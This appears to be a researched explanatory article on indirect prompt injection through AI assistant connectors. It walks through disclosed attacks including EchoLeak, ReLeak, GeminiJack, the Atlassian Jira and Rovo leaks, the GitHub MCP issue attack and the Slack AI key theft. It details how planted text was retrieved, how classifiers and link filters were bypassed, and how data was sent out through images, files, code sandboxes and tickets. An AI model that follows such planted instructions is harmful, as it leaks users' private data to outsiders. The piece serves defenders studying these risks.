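# How connectors and retrieval sources widen the attack surface for indirect prompt injection

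## How assistants read connected data and why text in it can act as an instruction

An AI assistant is an application built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. On its own, the model can draw only on its training data and what the user types, so companies link assistants to the places where they keep their work, such as mailboxes, shared drives, wikis and customer-support tickets. Such a link, called a connector, lets the assistant read from an outside service and often act in it. Connectors make an assistant far more useful, but they also expose the model to a good deal of text that neither the user nor the company wrote, and the model may follow instructions in that text. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content the assistant will read to change what the assistant does for its user.

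### One request, step by step

Suppose a support manager types "summarise this week's customer complaints" into an assistant with a connector to the company's ticket system. The application first adds this request to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The context also contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, each with a name and a description in ordinary language.

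The context does not contain the complaints yet, so the model first outputs a tool call, a request that software carry out an operation. Here it might be a search for tickets opened since Monday. The application passes the call to the ticket system, adds the text of the matching tickets to the context and runs the model again. The model may then write the summary or call another tool, say to look up a customer's order. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the weak points of such systems, describes a loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing the call and updating the state. The loop ends when the system meets the goal, runs out of budget or refuses.

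Once customers' tickets are in the context, the model's next output depends on them along with everything else there. Customers have therefore written part of the text that determines which tool the model calls next.

Many assistants make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the AI company that introduced MCP, reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the assistant application the "host". The host runs one or more "clients", which talk to "servers" that offer the tools. One server might search tickets, and another might send mail.

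The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user. Servers can also declare a format for their results, which lets software catch a missing field or a word where a number belongs. However, these format checks cannot distinguish a complaint from a command in the free-text part of a ticket.

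### Indexes, live calls and access tokens

The manager's tickets might come from an index built in advance. To build it, a program copies material from the source system, cuts it into passages and stores them in searchable form. When a request arrives, a retriever turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context. This process is called retrieval, and a store searched this way is a retrieval source. In a live tool call, the assistant instead queries the ticket system when the request arrives and copies nothing beforehand.

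Microsoft offers both designs for its Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, "synced" connectors index outside content and store each item with an access control list, which records who may open it. Microsoft says "federated" connectors leave content at its source, fetch it live over MCP on behalf of the signed-in user, and cannot write back. In ChatGPT, an ordinary connection to a Google account does not create a synced index, but a workspace administrator can set up indexing of Google Drive separately.

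Whether a connector syncs data or fetches it live affects timing more than exposure, because the text ends up in the same context either way. A synced connector checks for changes only periodically, so a planted passage can stay in the index for a while after someone deletes the original. A live call returns the current text. The access lists don't help much here, since they control who may read an item regardless of who wrote it. A stranger's ticket passes every permission check because the manager is allowed to read it.

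A connector needs an access token to read a user's data. The outside service issues this credential after the user signs in and consents, and the connector sends it with each request in place of a password. The token's permissions can be broad. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists them for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. One permission lets the assistant read the files that the signed-in user can access. Another maintains the connection without a fresh sign-in for every request, and where an organisation has switched on write actions, a further one lets the assistant update those files. Administrators can limit the connector to an approved list of sites, but by default it can reach whatever the user's account can, regardless of the task. When a manager asks about complaints, the assistant also has access to any contracts and salary sheets that the manager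 can open.

Approval settings determine when ChatGPT asks before using its access, as OpenAI explains, but they do not change what data it can reach. To remove that access, a user has to disconnect the app or have an administrator disable it.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, and solved it. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a website builds its queries by pasting a visitor's text straight into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the form expects a name can change the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command with blanks and supply the values separately. The database treats whatever arrives in a blank as a value, even if it looks like SQL.

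Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warned developers on behalf of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre not to expect the same fix to work. A language model processes its context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's rules, the manager's request and the customers' tickets all affect that prediction, and there is no separate slot for the tickets.

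Chat models receive markers that show whether text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and many models are trained to rank those sources in that order. These labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they "do not create a hard security boundary". Part of the reason is that models infer a passage's source more from how it reads than from its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

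*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) suggests that models follow the ranking only loosely. The experiment gave 14 models with publicly downloadable weights tasks in which instructions from the operator, the user, a tool result and other sources conflicted. The wording stayed fixed, and only the way each instruction reached the model changed. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the first won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model. When each had its own message, the first won in only 23 to 63%. In all twelve of the Alibaba Qwen models tested, an operator's policy at the start of the context lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly obeyed the policy when they acted at all. A keyword search found that fewer than 3% of replies flagged the conflict or hedged.

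The instructions in these tests were not attacks. Most concerned harmless choices, such as how to format the names in a file, and the tool result came from a configuration file, which a model might sensibly follow. Laddha and colleagues also did not test the strongest commercial models, which have become much better at resisting injected instructions. In a public challenge in 2026, one assistant withstood some 6,000 hostile emails, although Willison cautions that this guarantees nothing against a more sophisticated attacker. Still, a boundary between data and instructions that shifts when a line moves from one message to another is not reliable enough to protect a mailbox.

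*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. It rotates the numerical representation of data tokens, so the same word reaches the model in a different form depending on whether it appears in an instruction or a document. Models with this change scored better on tests of separation, even without dedicated safety training. The change makes a model less likely to mistake data for an instruction, whereas a parameterised query rules out that mistake in a database.

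Better labels would not settle whether to follow an instruction in retrieved text, because that also depends on the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a sentence that tells the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. The sentence is content to report if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A rule to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would therefore block work that users want done, and a filter that inspects the sentence without the user's request lacks the information to decide.

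### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a user who tries to make a public chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Until early 2023, researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone else. The attacker places instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, and the application then passes them to the model while serving an innocent user.

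"Not what you've signed up for" (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on its own test applications. It compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, since the text could affect whether and how the application called other services. It also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, open private data and send messages, though few such assistants existed then.

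Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in whose access the attacker can abuse. Someone who manipulates a chatbot from the keyboard usually has only their own access, while a customer who plants text in a ticket may be able to use the support manager's access without having an account on the assistant or interacting with it directly. The attacker may not have to wait for the manager to ask a question, because OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, which lets the sender choose when the task starts. Existing permissions and approval requirements still apply to those tasks.

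### What planted text can accomplish

Data theft is the harm that has drawn the most attention. Willison reduced it to three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. Untrusted content is text that someone without authority over the assistant could have written or altered. Data can leave in an email, but also when the assistant requests a web address or loads an image from an outside server, because the request itself can carry information.

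The support manager's assistant can read a private customer database and untrusted tickets. If it can also send replies, all three conditions hold, and a ticket could lead it to look up other customers' records and send them out. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, proved that the danger is practical. This kind of theft fails if any one condition is removed. Willison observes that when researchers report such an attack, the vendor usually responds by blocking the route used to send the data out.

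Blocking the ways data can leave does not prevent unwanted actions, however. An assistant that can close tickets, issue refunds or change a file's sharing settings can do damage inside the company's own systems even if no data reaches the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens Willison's third condition to cover any agent that can "change state or communicate externally". Meta advises that an agent without human supervision have at most two of three properties in a session: this ability, exposure to untrustworthy inputs, and access to sensitive systems or private data.

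Some harm needs no tool call. David C describes a recruiter's assistant that scores job applications, where a candidate's CV contains text that steers the assistant into approving the candidate. The text changes only the assistant's answer, and the recruiter acts on that answer. Meta counts this kind of misinformation among the less serious consequences and leaves it outside its rule. That may be too relaxed for a company that relies on such scores to hire.

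David C proposes planning as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst outcome would be. This suggests defining the attack surface in two parts. The first is the places where an outsider can put text that the assistant may read. The second is what that text can reach once it is in the context, which includes the data that the access tokens open, the actions that the tools permit, and the outlets through which data can leave.

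A connector can add to what outsiders can write, to what the assistant can access, or to both. A payroll database that only trusted staff can edit gives outsiders no new place to write, but it adds private data that an attacker could steal through text planted elsewhere. A tool that reads public web pages lets in text from almost anyone, and its requests can carry data out even if it holds no private data itself. A mailbox adds to both because strangers can write to it, its contents are private, and it can send messages. Each addition multiplies the possible paths between what outsiders write and what the assistant can access.

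## Email and calendar invitations: text that anyone can send

Few connected sources are as easy for an outsider to write to as an employee's mailbox. The outsider needs only an email address, and many people print theirs on a business card. Putting text into a company's ticket system takes more work, because the outsider has to find the support form and write as a customer.

### Why a mailbox is so exposed

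Phishing emails trick people into opening a file or giving up a password, so companies train staff to be suspicious of them. That training does little against indirect prompt injection, because the recipient may never look at the email. In a zero-click attack, the victim only has to use the assistant as usual.

A planted message can also sit unread for months and take effect when a question leads the assistant to retrieve it, whereas a phishing email does nothing until someone opens it. The sender can't predict when the assistant will retrieve the message or what else it will retrieve at the same time, but waiting takes no effort.

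Nearly every part of an email can carry text. Even a tool that lists recent messages without opening them may return subject lines and senders' names, which the sender wrote. If the assistant opens an attached PDF or spreadsheet, the file's contents enter the model's context too. Software that extracts text from a message can also include material that the mail program never displays, so even a careful reader may not see everything that reaches the model.

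Quoted threads make it hard to tell who wrote what. When a colleague forwards a stranger's email with the comment "can someone deal with this?", the stranger's words arrive inside a message from the colleague. An assistant that trusts internal mail would trust the stranger's words too. To avoid this, it would need to know who wrote each passage, but email programs generally record only who sent the whole message.

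### What sender authentication establishes

Email's original design let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards make this forgery harder. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain publishes. The third, DMARC, requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the domain in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

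Together, these checks make it difficult for a stranger to send mail that appears to come from a company's own domain. They don't show that the sender is honest or the content safe. An attacker can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's account also passes, because the mail comes from the supplier's servers. When a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the signature confirms that the colleague's company sent the whole message, including the paragraphs the stranger wrote.

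Authentication gives an assistant a fairly reliable way to tell internal messages from outside ones. A company could then exclude outside mail from retrieval, but it would lose answers about customers and suppliers. Authentication does not protect against an attacker who has no need to impersonate anyone, as in the EchoLeak attack.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email, even though only people inside the organisation can use it.

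Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time the details became public in June (Willison, 2025). The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and The Next Web gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

The head of the team, Ravia (2025), gives the fullest account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack began with an email from outside the organisation, which the attacker could send from any address. Microsoft runs a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions, to stop them before they reach Copilot's language model, but the classifier let this email through. Ravia says good training examples for these classifiers are scarce.

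Nothing more happened until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then searched the employee's sources and retrieved the email along with internal material. In Aim Labs' tests, Copilot retrieved the same email for questions on various topics, so the attacker did not have to guess exactly what the employee would ask.

The context now held both the attacker's instructions and the company's data. Following those instructions, the model picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

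Two safeguards should have prevented this last stage, but Aim Labs got past both. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, and its web page restricts which sites the browser may load images from. Some versions of the attack still needed the employee to click a link or accept an invitation to a shared site, but the final version needed neither.

Copilot also normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have led the employee to the strange email, but the attack kept the email out of the citations.

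A single attack therefore got past Microsoft's screening of the incoming text, the links in the answer, the image addresses and the citations. Each safeguard is sensible, but none addressed the underlying problem that a stranger's email could determine what Copilot did with internal data.

The attacker could obtain anything in the context, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This was only part of what the employee could open. For example, a question about a sales plan would expose that plan but not every file in the company. However, people tend to ask an assistant about the work that matters to them, and a long conversation adds more of it to the context.

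Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented the attack, although a Windows Central headline, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, suggests that different settings might have helped.

EchoLeak was a demonstration. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft confirmed that there were none. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it as the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on a commercial product that companies were using.

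### LLM scope violation

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection but argues that this category is too broad to guide a defence. The narrower term "LLM scope violation" covers cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent".

The argument for a narrower term is based on an analogy with older software flaws. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. One variety, the stack overflow, can overwrite the record of which instruction the program should run next. Singling out that variety let engineers design a specific defence, the "stack canary", which is a known value placed beside the record. The program stops if the value has changed. Ravia hopes that a precise description of attacks like EchoLeak will likewise help defenders know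 what to look for.

The sign to look for in EchoLeak is a mismatch in privilege. An outsider cannot open the company's documents but can send an email that influences a model with access to them. Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions regardless of who starts it. A flaw in such a program can let someone with few permissions reach files that they could not open themselves.

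This approach has a practical advantage over judging the email by its wording. Ordinary business mail is full of requests and instructions, so the presence of an instruction is little evidence of an attack. Software can often establish that a message came from outside and a document from inside without interpreting either.

The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on what the user has consented to. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to answer a supplier's emailed question about delivery dates. That request allows the assistant to use internal data on delivery dates, but not on the company's profit margins. Software that enforced the rule would have to work out how far the request extends. It would also have to determine when an outside passage had influenced the model's use of internal data, which is hard to observe.

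The term also leaves out some harmful attacks. An email that led an assistant to cancel a meeting would be an indirect prompt injection even if the assistant touched no confidential data. The concept is useful for describing what went wrong in EchoLeak, but it is unclear whether anyone can enforce it reliably. Ravia's article ends by presenting Aim Labs' own guardrail against scope violations but gives no measurements of how well it works.

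### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak came from the same team, then at Aim Security. Cato Networks bought the company in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, and both Microsoft's defences and the available models have changed since, which suggests that the problem was not limited to early products.

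All three attacks began the same way as EchoLeak. An outsider sent an email, the employee left it unread, and Copilot retrieved it while handling an ordinary request. Copilot then followed the planted instructions and used the employee's permissions to reach confidential data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

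| Outlet | What sent the data out | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | The employee's browser, by way of Microsoft's Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| A document that Copilot saved | Microsoft's background processing of files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

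The image attack is the closest to EchoLeak, because the data again left when the browser loaded a picture. SearchLeak, which required at least one click, had already used a similar route through Bing, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described CoSnitch, another way researchers found to leak data from Copilot.

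In the document attack, Copilot put confidential data in a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers later processed the file and followed the link. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, without anyone opening the file. Restricting which images a browser may load would not have stopped the attack, because it did not depend on the browser displaying anything.

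Copilot can run programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but in the code attack, Cato's researchers sent data from it straight to an outside server. A security team that relied on the documentation to list the ways data could leave the assistant would have left out the code interpreter. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that they had the same weakness.

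Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the code outlet within about seven weeks, while the other two stayed open for almost twelve weeks or longer. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, and its advisory says that customers don't need to do anything. When Cato published its findings, two of the three catalogue entries were still reserved, so the public could not read the full records.

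Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) describes the patches as closing the three routes by which data could leave. Willison had observed that this is the usual response. It is reasonable in an emergency, but anyone who finds another route can still use the rest of the attack. Copilot had also gained abilities since EchoLeak, such as writing files and running code, and ReLeak used both to get data out.

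Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security products for AI systems. Still, Microsoft patched all three flaws, and the same first steps had worked more than a year after EchoLeak was disclosed. These attacks suggest that Microsoft had not given Copilot a reliable way to keep an outsider's email from steering its work.

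Cato's method also suggests that such attacks will become easier to find. Under the researchers' direction, AI agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. A vendor can use the same approach to search for weaknesses before releasing a feature, but an attacker needs only one that the vendor missed.

Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's statement after EchoLeak, because an outside company cannot search Microsoft's records for signs of theft.

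### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation usually arrives as an email with a file that describes the event. The organiser can write free text in the title, location and description. Many calendar programs add the event provisionally before the recipient responds, so a stranger can often put text in the calendar as well as the mailbox. Google Calendar lets users restrict automatic entries to invitations from known senders or those they have responded to.

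Sender authentication works no better for calendar invitations than for ordinary email. If a calendar service sends the invitation on the organiser's behalf, the checks may confirm only that the service sent it, and anyone with an account can use the service. The organiser can also edit the description after guests accept, and the change appears in their calendars.

Assistants also read calendars differently from mailboxes. When a user asks for emails about a budget, the assistant retrieves messages that seem related to it, but when a user asks "what do I have on today?", it retrieves all the day's events, including any that a stranger added. People routinely ask such questions, sometimes aloud to a phone or speaker.

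Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair tested this channel in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They demonstrated 14 attacks that delivered instructions through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacks fell into five classes, according to whether they affected only the current conversation, altered the assistant's long-term memory, misused a tool, activated another of the assistant's agents, or opened other apps on the user's phone.

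Besides stealing data, the researchers made the assistant send spam, stream video of the user without permission and operate devices in a home, including its lights, window shutters and boiler. An attack that operates devices doesn't need to send data out, so blocking suspicious images and links would not stop it.

Nassi and colleagues then assessed the risk that each threat posed to users and rated 73% of the threats on their own list as high or critical. This figure does not measure how often an invitation would succeed against a typical user. The tests were also limited to Gemini as it was in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often newer models would follow the same text.

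Nassi and colleagues informed Google in February 2025 and published in August, after Google had introduced fixes. Google's defences included classifiers to detect injected instructions, checks on links in the assistant's answers and a step asking users to confirm sensitive actions. The researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium after accounting for the fixes. A Google security director told *Wired* that malicious hackers had not exploited the vulnerabilities.

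Asking the user for confirmation can stop a harmful action even after planted text has misled the model. It works best when the user can easily see that the action is wrong. Someone who asked about the day's meetings will notice a request to open the shutters. A request to send an email or update a document is harder to judge if the user asked for something similar, and the harmful part may be a single line in the text they are approving.

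## Documents, wikis, tickets and chat: text written by guests, customers and colleagues

People are less likely to expect a stranger's words in the company wiki or a shared spreadsheet than in their inbox, because wikis and shared spreadsheets require a login and look like the company's own. A login controls who can open a page, but a guest, a customer, a supplier or an employee in another department may have written the text on it.

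PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, audits nine common connectors in *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, including those for mail and calendars. For each one, it lists text that outsiders can write, sensitive data that the assistant can read, and actions the assistant can take. A single connector can therefore supply everything an attacker needs.

### Who can write to each source

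Outsiders usually become authors of a shared document when an employee invites them. A consultant with editing rights can change any paragraph, and one with commenting rights can add text in the margin. An outsider can also create a document and share it with an employee, whose searches may then return it alongside the company's own files.

Wikis contain text from guest editors and commenters, as well as text imported from elsewhere. If an employee copies a supplier's manual into the wiki, the page history lists the employee as the author even though the supplier wrote it. This complicates any defence that labels text by its origin, because each paragraph on a page may have a different author.

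Ticket systems exist to take in text from outsiders. Willison (2025) points out in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that companies often link the support system Zendesk to Jira, a tool for tracking work, so that incoming support emails can automatically become Jira tickets. A stranger can then add text to engineers' task list without any employee approving it.

Customer records fill up in a similar way, with text from enquiry forms, survey answers and emails to a support address. When a salesperson asks an assistant to summarise new enquiries, the assistant reads what potential customers typed.

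The workplace messaging service Slack lets two companies share a channel, so a supplier's staff can post messages where the customer's staff work. Other apps also post there, and members upload files they may not have written.

Many companies keep code on the hosting service GitHub, in public as well as private repositories. Anyone with an account can normally open an "issue" on a public repository to report a bug or ask for a feature, or open a "pull request" to propose a change to the code. Maintainers review a proposed change before accepting it, but an assistant may read it earlier, perhaps because a maintainer has asked for help with the review.

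These are typical arrangements, which a company can tighten:

| Source | Who can write | Review before the assistant reads the text | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents and comments | Employees, invited outsiders, authors of imported files | Usually none | Until someone deletes it |
| Wiki pages | Employees, guest editors, authors of imported pages | Usually none | Until someone edits it out, which may take years |
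| Support tickets and web forms | Customers, and often anyone who finds the form or email address | Usually none | Often long after the ticket closes |
| Chat channels | Employees, partner companies' staff, other apps, authors of uploaded files | Usually none | As long as the company's retention settings allow |
| Customer records | Staff, and anyone who fills in a form or survey | Usually none for free text | Usually as long as the record exists |
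| Public code repositories | Anyone with an account, through issues, comments and proposed changes | None for issues and comments; maintainers review code before accepting it | Closed issues normally remain readable |

Deleting planted text generally removes it from the assistant's reach, sometimes after a delay. Atlassian, which makes Jira and the wiki Confluence, says that content deleted in a connected product no longer appears in its Rovo assistant. But someone has to notice the text first, and copies can survive. If a support agent pastes a ticket into a wiki page and later deletes the ticket, the customer's words remain on the page under the agent's name.

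### GeminiJack: a shared document that chooses what to search for

Google's Gemini Enterprise answers employees' questions using their company's Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other Google Workspace data. In June 2025, Noma Security found that an outsider could extract this data by sharing a document with an employee. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that an email or a calendar invitation also worked.

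The document entered the model's context when the employee ran a routine search that it appeared to match, and the employee did not have to open it. Gemini then followed the planted instructions, searched the company's data for terms the attacker had chosen, and sent the results out through an image URL, as in EchoLeak.

GeminiJack, however, gave the attacker more control over what to steal. EchoLeak exposed only what was already in the context, but the document in GeminiJack triggered its own search, so a question about one subject could expose correspondence about another. The search could reach only the sources that the company had connected. According to Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, administrators choose these sources in advance and the system can then access them for every query.

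Google worked with Noma on a fix and had it in place by November 2025. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm.

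It's hard to judge how much the fix achieved. Noma wrote that the fix addressed the core confusion between instructions and content, but Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Google may have closed this attack path without giving the model a reliable way to tell instructions from content.

### Support tickets that carry the data back out

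An attacker can use a ticket system both to send in malicious instructions and to get data out. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated this in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, using Jira Service Management, the version of Jira for customer support. The three work at Cato Networks, whose researchers later published ReLeak.

In the demonstration, an outside customer submitted a ticket with planted instructions. A support engineer processed it using an assistant connected through Atlassian's MCP server, which the customer had no access to. The assistant followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data that the customer should never have seen, and wrote it into the ticket.

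Blocking images, links and outside web addresses would not have stopped this attack, because the data never left Atlassian's own product. A support assistant has to reply to customers, so a company cannot remove that ability. The company could have an employee read each reply before the assistant posts it, though this would take time.

Waizel and colleagues also describe how planted text could spread. An attacker who has taken over a partner company's account submits a request, and an employee later uses an assistant to answer it. The assistant then adds a comment with a harmful link to every open Jira issue. Employees would see the link in their own tickets, where they would have much less reason to distrust it than in a stranger's request.

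Atlassian had advertised its MCP server as a way to perform multi-step actions "all while keeping data secure". Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* quotes this claim alongside the attack. Atlassian's note on the risks of MCP advises customers to give an AI only the access and tools it needs, require human approval before it changes anything, and log what it does. This advice is sound, but customers have to implement it themselves.

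### Atlassian Rovo and the web-search switch

Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, works across Jira, Confluence and the outside services that a company connects to them. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes an attack that used an uploaded file. The user gave Rovo a document on backlog management that contained hidden instructions, and asked it to organise some Jira tickets.

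Rovo searched Jira and Confluence as the user had asked. It then added the contents of tickets and pages to the attacker's web address and opened it without asking for approval. The attacker could read the data in the website's logs. A user who returned to the chat saw sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the theft.

The victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request, so The Hacker News (2026) considers PromptArmor's label "zero-click" too strong. Both steps are ordinary uses of an assistant, though, and PromptArmor says the same instructions could arrive in a support ticket or through a connector, in which case the victim would not have to upload anything.

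Atlassian lets administrators turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, but the attack still worked with web search off. The setting disables the tool that searches the web but leaves a separate tool that opens a given address, and the attack needs only that second tool. Rovo can therefore still contact outside websites, which an administrator might reasonably expect the setting to prevent.

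PromptArmor traces the weakness to the lack of any check that stops Rovo from opening an address it has composed itself. Such an address can contain text from tickets Rovo has already read, unlike one that the user typed before Rovo read them. Restricting Rovo to addresses from the user or another trusted list would therefore prevent this kind of leak more reliably than the web-search setting. Rovo also displays images in its answers, which PromptArmor identifies as a second possible way to leak data but did not use in a full attack on Rovo.

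PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned it a case number but, according to PromptArmor, sent nothing further over the next two months despite several reminders. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August, and Atlassian does not appear to have announced one since. In July, Atlassian fixed RovoBlast, a separate flaw that required the victim to click a crafted link, but it is unclear from either disclosure whether that fix affected the file attack.

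Until Atlassian confirms a fix, administrators can restrict which apps and groups use Rovo. It is on by default for apps on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Blocking it in one Jira app does not remove Rovo's search and chat if another Jira app on the same site still has it enabled.

### A public bug report that opens private code

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack through the official GitHub MCP server, which lets an assistant work with a user's repositories. The user in the demonstration had a public repository and several private ones. The attacker posted an issue on the public repository, as any GitHub member could.

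When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it read the planted one. It then fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could see it. This included details of the private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose "always allow" instead and stop watching. This is understandable, because an assistant going through a list of issues may ask for approval dozens of times, nearly always for something harmless.

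The GitHub server worked as designed. It returned an issue that the assistant had asked for and accepted a pull request from an account that was entitled to make one. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem by changing the server alone. It recommends limiting an assistant to one repository per session, with software that blocks calls to any other repository. An issue on the public game could then no longer lead the assistant to private code, but a developer whose task spans two repositories would have to split it up. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

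In August 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a narrower safeguard that scans MCP tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and can stop them from leaking. Such secrets are the data a thief could use most immediately. The safeguard would probably not have caught the salary or the planned move, since neither looks like a credential.

The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time. Models have since become better at resisting planted instructions, but repositories remain a concern. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and development work, can lead coding agents to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

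### The colleague as attacker

Some attackers already have an account. An employee, a contractor or anyone who has stolen an employee's password may be able to write in places where a manager's assistant will look, but be unable to open what the manager can.

An early example involved Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions using a company's Slack messages. In the August 2024 attack described in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer had stored an API key (a credential that lets one program use another) in a private channel. The attacker could not open that channel, but could create a public one with no other members and post instructions there.

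Slack AI searched public channels, including ones the person asking had never joined. When the developer asked about the key, Slack AI retrieved both the private message and the attacker's post. It answered with a link that invited the developer to log in again and contained the key in its address. The key reached the attacker only if the developer clicked the link. Slack AI cited only the developer's own channel as its source, which would have made the attack hard to trace.

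PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members of a workspace search its public channels was "intended behavior". PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required an existing account in the workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain what the patch changed.

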